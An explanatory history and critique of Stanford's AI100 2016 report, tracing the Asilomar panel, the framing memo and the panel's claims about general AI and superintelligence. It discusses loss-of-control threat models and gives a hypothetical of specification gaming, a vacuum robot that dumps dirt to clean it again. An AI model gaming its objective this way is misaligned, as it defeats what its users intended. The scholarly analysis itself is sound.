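# The Stanford One Hundred Year Study's 2016 report, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030"

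## How the One Hundred Year Study began, 2008–2014

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a programme at Stanford University that commissions an expert report on AI and its effects on society about every five years. Its founders want it to run for at least a century. Seventeen researchers wrote the first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), about how AI would change a typical North American city by 2030. Most of the report covers subjects such as cars, hospitals, schools and jobs, but the panel also found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

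The argument over that sentence depends on five terms. *Specialised AI* is built for one kind of task, such as recognising speech or driving a car. All AI products in 2014 were specialised. *General AI*, which the 2016 panel called "general purpose" AI, could do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. A *superintelligence* would far exceed people across nearly all of those tasks. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

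The fear that links these terms goes roughly like this. Designing AI is itself an intellectual task, so a general AI could design a better successor, that successor could do the same, and the process might end in a superintelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good called this loop an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. If the makers of the first machine specified its goal badly, which is easy to do, they might then face a system that pursues the wrong goal and that they cannot switch off. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up.

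### The public argument of 2014 and 2015

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that such a system could escape human control and that researchers should learn how to prevent this before anyone builds one. By May 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates had also voiced alarm, as Markoff (2015) reported in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*. Gates said he did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

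An open letter of 11 January 2015 was much calmer. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed it at first, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the number later passed 8,000. They asked for research on AI systems that reliably do what people want. The letter doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. Russell and colleagues addressed the long-term worry in the accompanying research agenda, whose second half covers systems that might surpass people in most cognitive tasks. They compared early work on such systems to home insurance, which justifies a modest premium if the chance of a fire is not negligible. They thought few researchers could confidently call the chance of such systems negligible, given experts' past predictions. Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed nuclear energy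 as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction.

At least three of the seven people who first ran AI100 and at least four of the seventeen who wrote its first report signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who founded AI100, was one of the signatories.

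Horvitz and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich set out their views in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, published in Communications of the ACM in October 2015. They judged the risk of losing control of AI to be "very small and far in the future", but still wanted computer scientists to study it. They argued that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what the field knows about computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Some problems of learning and reasoning need so much computation that even a smarter machine would get stuck on them. They conceded that nobody had done formal work on the point and that machines redesigning themselves might still make large jumps in competence. They gave more space to five nearer risks, including software bugs, cyberattacks and systems that take instructions too literally. They also pointed out that an autonomous system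 with access to weapons or financial markets "would not need to be particularly intelligent" to be dangerous.

### The Asilomar panel, 2008–2009

Horvitz had taken up these fears several years before the public argument of 2014. He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society, from 2007 to 2009, and in 2008 he convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He did so partly because he was irritated with people who predicted a "singularity", the moment at which machines surpass human intelligence and history becomes unpredictable. He told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that technologists were replacing religion with ideas that resembled the Rapture. He felt that AI scientists would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later.

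The task he gave the panel was open-minded, at least on paper. AAAI's page on the project has the members considering whether machines might reach or surpass human intelligence, and when, and responding to concerns about loss of human control. They were to sort the "myths and potential realities" of long-term anxieties and to think about guidelines for research. Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel, which had 25 members including themselves. All the panelists worked in three groups:

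- David McAllester led the group on pace, concerns and control, which took up the fears of the public, of novelists and of futurists.
- Milind Tambe led the group on potentially disruptive advances, which looked mainly at the near term.
- David Waltz led the group on ethical and legal challenges.

After several months of e-mail and telephone discussion, panel members met in late February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Horvitz chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on how to handle recombinant DNA, then a new technique for altering genes, after halting some of their own experiments. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison, pointing out that the biologists had faced a sudden breakthrough, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

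That interim report, from August 2009, expresses "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The first group wanted scientists to explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were, and to turn attention to shorter-term practical problems. But its members also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could show how likely its different versions were. The two recommendations are hard to reconcile, because if the field still lacked a definition good enough to study, its reassurance to the public rested on little more than the judgement of experienced people.

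The other two groups dealt with dangers that did not depend on superintelligence. Criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns about its victims over a long time and then strikes in secret. The panel knew of no such case but advised preparing for one. Lawyers would have to decide who is liable when an autonomous system does costly and unforeseen damage. Engineers would need better ways to pass control between machine and operator. According to The New York Times, the scientists also agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would.

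There was real disagreement behind the word "overall." McAllester, who chaired the group on loss of control, thought that computers would definitely outthink people some day, possibly within a couple of decades. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described their conversation in *The Singularity* (2009), a post on his blog, Computational Complexity. McAllester expected computers that people can easily converse with, followed by a computer that repeatedly improves itself. Fortnow disagreed because he believed that people think in ways no computer can. The split is clearer in later summaries of the panel's work than in the interim report. Grosz's 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, list differences of opinion among AI researchers over loss of control, and Horvitz's 2016 slides of the same title include differences over superintelligence in the findings.

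Outsiders also objected to the interim report. The editors of a 2012 book reprinted it with replies, including one by the AI researcher Itamar Arel (in Horvitz and Selman, 2012, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*). Arel attributed the panel's scepticism to disappointment that the great breakthrough had not come, which led the panel to reason from the narrow systems it had. He argued that a breakthrough might still come soon and named "deep machine learning", which uses many-layered networks, as one promising approach. He warned that dismissing the scenarios outright could be a historic mistake.

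In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the meeting, Selman recalls that the panel had felt no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He reports that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years of trying. He credits this partly to neural networks, which many researchers had given up on, and says the field had not predicted the advance. This weakens the 2009 panel's case for calm, which had rested in large part on slow progress.

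### A hundred-year programme at Stanford

In *Reflections and Framing*, his memo launching AI100, Horvitz (2014) writes that the Asilomar discussions had raised more questions than a single study could settle. He wanted a programme that would keep returning to them and build up an archive, and he chose a university as the most stable host. Early in 2014 he took the idea to Stanford, where he had studied. The president, John Hennessy, liked it, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015). Grosz and Stone (2018) write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the university accepted in June and the project started in December. An endowment is to support it for as long as Stanford exists. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor who helped to set it up, argued for a university host in Campus Technology's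 *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015), saying that although nobody can know what AI will mean in 50 or 70 years, Stanford will probably still exist.

The Standing Committee, whose membership rotates, runs the programme. About every five years it recruits a new Study Panel to write a report, sets the subject in a written task called the charge, and afterwards brings the findings to governments, industry and the public. The panel has roughly a year to assess how AI has advanced, how it is affecting people and what to do about it. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a nearly identical version of Horvitz's memo, also lets the committee call special studies between the regular ones, so it can address urgent matters sooner.

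The first Standing Committee had seven members and was chaired by Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard. Four members had belonged to the AAAI panel: Grosz, Horvitz, Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell. Five of the 2016 report's seventeen authors had also been on the panel, including their chair, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin. Sheila McIlraith, who was also at Asilomar, chairs the committee in 2026, according to AI100's site.

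### The framing memo

Horvitz's memo lists eighteen sample topics that future panels might study, including privacy, law, economics, neuroscience and whether a machine could be conscious. One of his more specific questions is whether a system that sounds like a person on the telephone should have to disclose that it is automated.

Several entries deal with serious harm. In the entry on warfare, Horvitz notes that weapon systems had used AI for decades. He asks what new kinds of autonomy in choosing targets might emerge as rivals compete, and what conventions could restrain them. In the entry on criminal uses, he discusses the malware that had worried the 2009 panel. He imagines a program that follows a person across devices and services, draws deep inferences about them, runs experiments to improve its skills, and then commits financial crimes undetected.

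Loss of control has its own entry, one of the longest. Horvitz describes two routes to a superintelligence that does not act as people wish, one through slow, insidious refinement and the other through a rapid explosion. He asks whether such outcomes are possible, how they could come about, what people could do in advance to make them less likely, and what research would help. A neighbouring entry on safety partly answers these questions. It proposes work on specifying and verifying safe behaviour, and on systems that can recognise when they know too little to act and turn to a person for help. Safety researchers could have endorsed most of this programme, and some were already working on it.

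The tone then shifts when Horvitz writes that anxieties about loss of control need addressing "even if they are unwarranted". He says studies could reduce them either by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or by guiding efforts to make those outcomes less likely. The second approach takes the danger seriously, but he describes the benefit of both as less anxiety and does not mention that a good study might leave its readers more worried. Elsewhere in the list he proposes studying the fear itself. Under psychology he asks what lies behind fears of superintelligence and how films and stories feed them. Under communication he asks whether anxiety that "some consider premature or erroneous" could slow or stop research that would benefit humanity.

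He also predicts that missed opportunities to use AI "will likely continue to outweigh" the concerns that some people had voiced. Hospitals, schools and transport systems were slow to adopt AI methods that already worked, and he believes the delay wasted money and led to deaths. He gives no figures for his prediction, which is plausible enough when the comparison is with the harm that AI was doing in 2014. It is much weaker against an existential risk, because the loss would be so great that even a small probability of it could outweigh the missed opportunities. Russell and colleagues made this point in their insurance argument. The memo doesn't estimate that probability, which would be needed to settle the matter.

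The memo was not binding. Horvitz told The Stanford Daily that its list was only a first framing and the topics might change. In the summer of 2015, Grosz was still collecting ideas from researchers at a major AI conference, where participants in one exercise were asked to name a damaging or even catastrophic outcome of AI systems in use and ways to make it less likely. The Standing Committee was responsible for the choice, and that same summer it chose daily life in a North American city, a far narrower topic, for its first panel.

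## Why the first panel studied a North American city in 2030

The Standing Committee set the first Study Panel two goals in a document dated August 2015, *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel* (Grosz, Altman and colleagues, 2015). The first was to identify the advances AI might make over the next fifteen years and how they might affect daily life. The second was to help steer those developments by discussing the design of AI systems and the policies that should govern them. The committee expected effects on work, transport, healthcare, the environment, urban planning, public safety, government, personal relationships and how people see themselves. It also thought surprises were likely, because AI might gain abilities nobody had anticipated or the anticipated abilities might be disruptive in unexpected ways.

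The panel's charge also included examining how the branches of AI and their uses depend on one another, according to Grosz and Stone. Neither their account of the charge nor the committee's summary mentions general AI or loss of control.

### How the committee narrowed the subject

The committee had considered three other kinds of study. The first was a survey of the state of AI's subfields. The second was a close look at a single technology, such as machine learning or natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The third was a study of one application area, such as healthcare or transport.

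The panel decided against all of them for much the same reason. The committee argues in the preface to AI100's 2016 report that the uses of AI will not develop independently of one another or of other changes in society. Grosz told The Daily Texan (*UT professor leads first panel for 100 year artificial intelligence study*, 2016) that the members wanted to avoid "single-focus isolated topics" and to place the technologies in the world, where their impact shows. The panel later wrote that self-driving cars, for example, could change how far from work people live, how much parking a city needs and whether anyone still drives a taxi for a living. A study of driving technology alone might easily have missed most of these effects.

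The option of studying a single technology looks better now than it probably did in 2015, because work on natural language processing later led to ChatGPT. But a panel that chose that option in 2015 would have had no system like ChatGPT to study.

After choosing the theme "AI and Life in 2030", the committee narrowed it to North American cities. It chose cities because of their central role in human life and because, it said, most people live in large urban areas. Grosz and Stone add that cities are where many AI technologies are likely to come together in the same people's lives. The committee limited the study to North America because cities and cultures around the world vary too much for the panel to have covered them properly in the time it had.

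The committee still expected the findings to have "broader global relevance", and it planned to widen later studies. But if cities vary too much to study at once, findings about one kind of city may not apply to others. For instance, the panel predicted that city-dwellers will own fewer cars, but that prediction has little relevance in a city where most households have never owned one.

The committee did not explain the fifteen-year horizon in the preface, nor did Grosz and Stone in their article. For each subject, the panel looked back fifteen years, to about 2000, as well as forward to 2030. One advantage of this horizon is that readers can check the forecasts within their own lifetimes. The committee evidently wanted the forecasts checked, since it hoped both the successful and the failed predictions would be useful to later panels.

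The look back also showed how much can change in fifteen years. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a desert contest for driverless vehicles, and no team finished. By 2015 companies were running autonomous cars on city streets, which the panel noted few people had predicted in 2000. A forecast for the next fifteen years therefore needed wide margins of error, and the panel's charge had also allowed for surprises.

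### Ten months from first meeting to publication

When AI100 started in December 2014, the committee thought it had several years to shape the project, bring in people from the social sciences and humanities, pick a topic and recruit a panel. It dropped that plan within a few months because, as Grosz and Stone explain, AI was entering daily life and attracting intense public interest and scrutiny too quickly. Some of that scrutiny was the alarm over superintelligence that Hawking, Musk and Gates had voiced. Public fear of this long-term danger probably helped speed up the study, which examined much nearer dangers.

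The panel began work in mid-autumn 2015, with no earlier report to use as a model. In a series of online sessions, its members brainstormed which parts of the economy seemed most likely to be where AI would affect city life by 2030. In February 2016 they met at the AAAI's annual conference and drafted sections of the report in one day. They revised the drafts repeatedly to make them readable for the general public.

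The panel last met in July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), where its members agreed on the main messages to print in the report's margins. Grosz and Stone give the year as 2017, but this must be a mistake, because the report came out in 2016. AAAI's *IJCAI 2016 Proceedings* (2016) lists the 2016 conference as taking place in New York on 9–15 July.

Grosz, Stone and Altman (2016) e-mailed colleagues that the full report would appear at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 31 August. That was about seven weeks after the New York meeting and roughly ten months after the panel started. The report was 28,000 words long, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*.

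The Standing Committee stayed involved after giving the panel its charge. The report's acknowledgments thank it for its input, and thank Grosz in particular for "mediating between two large, very passionate committees". The committees evidently had disagreements, but the acknowledgments don't describe them.

### The seventeen authors

Thirteen of the seventeen panel members worked at universities. Stone and William Press were at the University of Texas at Austin, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Julie Shah were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The other four were Rodney Brooks of the robot maker Rethink Robotics; Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research; Astro Teller of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects; and Oren Etzioni, who ran the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

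Only two of the panel's seventeen members worked outside North America: Sarit Kraus at Bar-Ilan University in Israel and Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Kevin Leyton-Brown was in Canada and the other fourteen were in the United States. Most were computer scientists or roboticists. The exceptions included the law professor Ryan Calo, the economist Brynjolfsson, and AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies.

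In the 2016 preface, the committee described the panel as diverse in specialty, region, gender and career stage. But two years later, Grosz and Stone acknowledged that the shortened timetable had left the panel less diverse than ideal in geography and field, and that some readers had noticed. By then the committee had added members from the social sciences and humanities and was designing a more inclusive process for the next report.

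The panel members' views on long-term risk were also lopsided, which their admission does not cover. None of the seventeen worked mainly on how to keep control of systems more capable than people. Nobody came from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which both worked on this full time. Tambe, who had led the Asilomar group that looked mainly at the near term, was on the panel. McAllester, who had led the group on loss of control and expected computers to outthink people, was on neither the panel nor the Standing Committee.

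Still, several members knew the safety researchers and sympathised with some of their aims. Brynjolfsson, who had signed the January 2015 open letter, also sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the letter, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

David Parkes of Harvard came closest to doing safety research himself. *AI Researcher David Parkes* (Kumar, 2016) describes his project, which had a recommended grant of $200,000 from the institute's programme, funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Parkes asked how to reward individual AI systems so that they behave well as a group. When a self-driving car turns left across traffic, for example, separate systems may control the steering, speed and sensors. Each has its own objective, but together they must get the car across without hitting anyone. Parkes drew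 on mechanism design, the part of economics that works out rules under which self-interested participants produce a good overall result.

Parkes told the institute that this research had informed his thinking about AI in cities. He hoped that early experience with self-driving cars and home robots would show where it is hard to build systems whose goals match people's values. That is a safety question, so the city theme left some room for such questions. But Parkes was studying how fairly ordinary systems work together, which didn't require assuming that any of them would surpass people.

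The panel included people who supported safety research in general, but nobody whose job was to argue that the long-term danger from AI was serious. Such a member would very likely have objected to any sentence about general AI that went further than the evidence, even if the panel's overall judgement had stayed the same.

### The eight domains

The panel divided city life into eight domains and named a main difficulty for each.

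| Domain | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Self-driving cars, delivery drones, traffic control | Making safe and reliable hardware |
| Home and service robots | Vacuum cleaners, robots that deliver packages or clean offices | Making safe and reliable hardware |
| Healthcare | Decision support for doctors, patient monitoring, surgical robots | Working smoothly with human experts |
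| Education | Machine tutors, large online courses | Working smoothly with human experts |
| Low-resource communities | Predicting which children are at risk of lead poisoning, distributing food | Gaining public trust |
| Public safety and security | Surveillance, fraud detection, predicting crime | Gaining public trust |
| Employment and workplace | Automation of tasks and jobs, sharing the gains | Overcoming the fear that machines will marginalise people |
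| Entertainment | Social networks, music composed with AI | The risk that people will spend less time with one another |

This list differs somewhat from the topics in the charge. It adds education, home robots and entertainment, and leaves out the environment and people's view of themselves. The report covers government in a separate part on public policy.

The choice partly followed what the members knew. Stone had worked on self-driving cars since 2003, and he said in UT Austin's *Q&A with Peter Stone* that transport and service robots excited him most, if only because he had made his biggest research contributions there. This expertise strengthened the individual chapters, since people who build robots know how often they break. But it also meant the panel had nobody to propose subjects outside its members' specialties.

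The method of selecting domains mattered at least as much. The panel looked for those in which AI was *most likely* to have an impact, which is useful to a city government deciding how many parking garages to build. However, this method excludes improbable but enormous dangers from the start, and the insurance argument of Russell and colleagues was about those dangers.

Grosz and Stone also report that the panel gave little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because it wanted a balanced and sober assessment. The account of the charge contains no such instruction, so this looks like the panel's own decision. The two sides disagreed about whether the warnings about superintelligence were too pessimistic, and the decision came close to assuming an answer.

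### What fell outside the scope

The committee explains in the preface that the report leaves out military uses of AI because it focuses on North American cities. It adds that it did not mean to play down the importance of watching these uses carefully, including developments that might be destabilising.

The committee had good reason to add that. On 28 July 2015, weeks before it finished the charge, AI and robotics researchers released an open letter at IJCAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control and predicted that deploying such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists Grosz, Horvitz and Mitchell among the signatories.

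Three of the committee's seven members had therefore endorsed the view that these weapons could arrive well before 2030. The subject fit within the fifteen-year horizon, but the choice to study a city excluded it. Horvitz had listed warfare among the topics in his framing memo, so the committee knew it was postponing the subject. Grosz and Stone expected future panels to deal with it, and Stone told The Daily Texan that later studies might turn to the military and to other parts of the world. The second panel, in 2021, worked from a more general set of questions. In Stanford HAI's *New report assesses progress and risks artificial intelligence*, Stone said he expected later panels to revisit those questions every five years.

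Loss of control fit poorly with both the 2030 date and the focus on a city. Superintelligence, if it comes at all, may well come after 2030, outside the period the study covered. A superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten people in cities along with everyone else, but in the loop that I. J. Good described, the danger would start with machines doing AI research, not in hospitals or schools. None of the eight domains covers scientific research, so the panel could have written well about all of them without encountering the problem.

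The committee flagged the military gap in the preface but not this one, although Horvitz's memo had covered both subjects. A reader could easily conclude that the panel had looked into the matter and found little.

The narrow scope explains why the report has no chapter on superintelligence, but even with a 2030 horizon, it did not by itself prevent the panel from recommending preparation for one. If a superintelligence were to arrive in 2045 and researchers needed twenty years to learn how to control it, they would have to start in 2025, within the panel's fifteen years. The charge asked for actions that would improve future outcomes, so the panel could have discussed such research without forecasting beyond 2030.

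The scope also did not require the panel to judge the danger from AI, but it did so anyway. When the panel found no cause for concern about an "imminent" threat, it at least kept to the period it had studied. But it also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not "even possible", a claim that applies as much to 2130 as to 2030. The claim may be true, but it needs a separate argument, because nothing the panel could learn about traffic, tutoring or elder care over fifteen years would be enough to support it.

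The panel also looked further ahead on other subjects. When discussing jobs, for example, it considered a longer term in which AI creates wealth in a radically different way and everyone is entitled to a share. The members evidently did not treat 2030 as a strict limit and chose which distant questions to take up.

The panel had an understandable reason to discuss superhuman robots, the most famous story about AI. The preface lists the general public first among the report's intended readers, ahead of industry, governments and AI researchers. Stone told Stanford News that most of what people knew about AI came from science fiction, and that the study would provide a more realistic basis for discussion. The report spent only a few sentences on superhuman robots, while each of the eight domains got a chapter with a history, a forecast and a discussion of obstacles. But Horvitz made those sentences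 prominent when he presented the report in December 2016. He gave them a slide headed "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'" and showed it before any of the findings about city life.

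## What the report said about general AI and threats to humankind

AI100's 2016 report has no chapter on general AI and does not contain the words "superintelligence", "singularity" or "existential". Readers have to piece together the panel's view from five short statements, some of which claim much more than others.

| Statement | Where it stands | Period it covers | How firmly the panel puts it |
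|---|---|---|---|
| AI is not an imminent threat to humankind | Executive summary, p. 4 | The near future | "No cause for concern" |
| No machine has "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" | Executive summary, p. 4 | 2016 and the near future | Certain for 2016; not "likely" soon |
| AI systems will not choose by themselves to harm people | Overview, p. 10 | The near term | Such a choice is not "likely" |
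| There is no race of superhuman robots | Overview, p. 6 | The "horizon", then no limit at all | "Probably" not "even possible" |
| AI will not suddenly replace all human jobs | Chapter on employment, p. 39 | One generation | "Highly unlikely" |

Four of the five passages on these subjects are in the executive summary and the overview, which fill the eight pages after the preface. Grosz and colleagues circulated those pages before the full report came out, so some readers saw the verdict on superhuman robots before they could read the chapters. The chapters don't contain a longer version of the argument for that verdict. Readers have to reconstruct the panel's argument from the chapters' definition of intelligence and some remarks about how AI works and progresses.

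### What each statement claims

The finding that AI is not an "imminent threat to humankind" is fairly modest, since somebody who expected dangerous machines in 2050 could have agreed with it. The panel directed it against "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press", and Russell and colleagues had not predicted an imminent disaster in their research agenda either. A hurried reader could still remember only the words "no cause for concern" from the panel's sentence.

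The next sentence in the executive summary gives a reason: nobody had developed a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to in the near future. The panel doesn't define the phrase, and machines with goals of some kind already existed. An appendix describes how chess programs such as Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat the world champion in 1997, search for moves that lead to the goal of winning. Presumably Deep Blue didn't count because its goal ended with the game and people decided whether it played another.

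That distinction is partly sensible. A program that does one job and then stops has little chance to work around the people in charge of it, and nearly all AI systems in 2016 were like that. But a lack of "intent" is little reassurance, because a machine can do great harm without any. In an example from Russell and colleagues, a robot vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt so that it can clean it up again, without any intent to harm. The panel came close to this point when it discussed the law. It thought AI systems might behave in ways their designers had not expected, and might do things that would be crimes if a person did them. Courts would then struggle, because American criminal law attaches great importance to intent.

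The panel thought it unlikely that near-term systems would "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people", but added that people could use AI for harmful purposes. The prediction about autonomous harm is probably the safest of the five statements, mainly because it covers so little. It leaves out accidents, such as the fatal 2016 crash of a partly self-driving Tesla, which the panel mentions twice. It also leaves out the scenario behind the fear of losing control, in which a system pursues a badly specified goal and harms people as a side effect.

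The panel makes its boldest claim in the third sentence of the overview, where it writes that no race of superhuman robots is on the horizon "or probably even possible". The executive summary, which keeps to the near future, makes no comparable claim. The sentence is still easy to find, because AI100's *Overview* has its own page on Stanford's website and the claim is in the opening paragraph.

If the panel meant the walking machines seen in films when it wrote of "a race of superhuman robots", it had good evidence that they were a long way off. The first commercial home robot, the Electrolux Trilobite, came out in 2001. The Roomba followed a year later at a tenth of the price, with 512 bytes of memory. By the time sixteen million Roombas had been produced, robot vacuum cleaners still worked only on flat areas, and the many other home robots people had expected had not appeared. According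 to the report's chapter on home robots, the hardware was hard to build and few applications were worth buying.

The difficulty of building robots has no bearing on software that outthinks people, because software doesn't need a body. If the panel meant any machine that far exceeds people at most tasks, it was calling superintelligence probably impossible at any date, and the problems of robot vacuum cleaners aren't evidence for that. The context suggests the panel meant machines like those in films, because the paragraph is about films and novels. But a reader who had heard the warnings of Hawking or Musk would very likely have taken the sentence as a reply to them.

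Of the report's statements on this subject, only the one on jobs appears in a chapter. It is also the closest the panel came to a dated forecast about general AI. Some people feared that AI would replace all human jobs within a single generation, including those that are "largely cognitive or involve judgment". The panel called this highly unlikely. A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, so the forecast runs into the 2040s, well past 2030. To take every job, AI would have to do nearly everything that people do for pay. A forecast about jobs isn't quite a forecast about general AI, though, because employers might need decades to replace everyone even if a general AI already existed, and many jobs would also need good robot bodies.

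The same page of AI100's report contains a much more dramatic, undated forecast. In the long run, the panel wrote, an even larger share of workers might lose well-paid cognitive jobs than had lost factory jobs, and most citizents might find that their labour no longer paid for an acceptable standard of living. The panel suggested that our artificially intelligent "children" might then support us, as children in traditional societies support their ageing parents. Machines that left most people unable to earn a living would have to do a very wide range of mental work. They could be a huge collection of specialised systems, and they need not endanger anyone's life. But because the panel took this prospect seriously, it had reason to ask what else such machines could do.

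### Specialised systems

The panel based its views on general AI mainly on its observation that each AI system in 2016 did one kind of task, and that each application "requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". (This wording is from the overview; the executive summary has "typically requires".) The panel saw no sign, in any of the approaches it considered, that a "general purpose" AI existed at the time.

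The chapters of AI100's report contain plenty of support for this. In medicine, for example, programs had rapidly become much better at interpreting photographs from the web, but had not improved nearly as much at reading medical scans. The hard part was judging whether a slightly darker smudge in the liver might be cancer, rather than recognising the liver, and strict regulations govern such judgements. Healthcare rules also made it hard to pool images from different hospitals. The panel doubted that fully automated radiology would arrive within fifteen years.

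Grosz and Stone put the argument more fully in 2018. They wrote that helping to drive a car and folding laundry make very different demands on reasoning and need very different algorithms, so an AI that can do one can't necessarily do the other. People can do both, so they tend to treat one intelligent act as a sign of general ability, which misleads them when they judge machines. Grosz and Stone described general-purpose AI as a capability that could be added to any device to make it more intelligent, and said that it "remains science fiction".

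This is a good argument against the common mistake of assuming that because a car can drive itself, machines will soon think like people. Many advances would still be needed. When the report came out, Stone said in Robohub's *What artificial intelligence will look like in 2030* (2016) that specialised AI applications would become more common and more useful by 2030. He also expected them to create profound challenges for jobs and incomes.

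The argument is weaker as evidence about the future of general AI. It shows that nobody had a general system in 2016 and that the usual way of building products was not going to produce one by accident. It leaves open whether researchers would find another way, or whether their existing methods would become more general. The report contains signs that existing methods were becoming more general. Deep learning had transformed computer vision and was "making significant inroads" into audio, speech and language. Researchers were working on transfer learning, in which a system learns a new task faster by using what it learned on a similar one. In the section on definitions, the panel wrote that developers were "improving, generalizing, and scaling up" the intelligence found on smartphones.

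The years of careful construction went into particular products, while the learning methods those products used were increasingly shared. The panel knew this, since it wrote that AI systems draw on "common research and technologies", but it did not ask how general a system built on those methods might become.

### Gradual progress

The panel also expected AI to advance in small steps. It introduced this idea through the "AI effect", people's habit of no longer calling a technology AI once they are used to it. The panel expected this pattern to continue, and wrote that AI does not deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue" but keeps improving incrementally. The AI effect is odd evidence for gradual progress, because people could also get used to a sudden advance and stop calling it AI.

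Chess is a better example, because anyone who worried about machines winning at it had decades of warning. Alan Turing, who had no powerful computer, once played a game by simulating one by hand, taking about half an hour per move. Chess programs became proficient only after many improvements in the 1960s and 1970s at several universities and a research institute in Moscow. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 in 1997.

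The panel repeats this premise in the policy section, which is also online as AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future*. It expects no "sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves" and says their absence will make it easier for people to adapt. In the next sentence, it concedes that small improvements in techniques, computing power or data can occasionally lead to "novel, game-changing applications".

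The two sentences are consistent if read literally, because the premise is about techniques and the concession is about applications. Suppose a speech recogniser mishears one word in five. Few people will dictate letters to it. If engineers gradually cut the errors to one word in a hundred, at some point it becomes worth using, and a whole market may appear within a year or two. The effect on people is abrupt even though the technique improved smoothly. But people have to adapt to applications, so the concession makes the premise much less reassuring than it was supposed to be. Danger also depends on what a system can do, however small the last technical step was.

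Elsewhere in the report there are more surprises than one would expect from a gradualist panel:

- The executive summary calls the rate of progress in AI "patchy and unpredictable".
- The transport chapter describes the progress of self-driving cars between 2004 and 2012 as "speedy and surprising", and warns that their arrival in daily life may be sudden enough to surprise the public.
- In computer vision, the support vector machine had been the method of choice for most classification tasks until just a few years before the report, when neural networks overtook it.
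- The panel thought "a larger wave" of applications might hit once neural networks could run on chips designed to imitate the brain.

The panel could fairly have replied that sixty years of AI had brought several surprises but no leap to general AI. Expecting small steps is usually right when forecasting the next few years of a technology. But if progress is unpredictable, a forecaster should allow for a wide range of outcomes, and the panel's wording on jumps leaves little room for the fast ones.

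Gradual progress supports the finding that AI was no *imminent* threat, since a field that moves in small steps should give some notice before it produces anything dangerous. But it can't support the claim that superhuman machines are probably impossible, because steady progress over a long enough time could lead to them.

The 2016 panel also relied on progress being gradual without mentioning the best-known argument that it might not last. I. J. Good had argued that progress would speed up once machines did the research themselves, and a record of progress made entirely by human researchers is weak evidence about what would happen then. The 2009 Asilomar panel had at least discussed this idea, known as the intelligence explosion, and recorded its scepticism.

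### The limits of deep learning

By 2016 deep learning had displaced most other approaches. According to AI100's survey of research trends, theorem proving and logic-based reasoning were getting less attention, partly because researchers found it hard to connect them to the real world. Planning had also lost attention because it relied on assumptions that real situations seldom satisfy. Even Bayesian reasoning, which works with probabilities and had been very popular until recently, was being "drowned by the deluge of data".

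The panel expected some of these older methods to return as practitioners came to realise the "inevitable limitations of purely end-to-end deep learning approaches". In an end-to-end system, a single neural network learns the whole path from raw input to final output, without hand-designed parts. The panel advised young researchers to learn what the field had achieved in its first fifty years so they wouldn't reinvent it.

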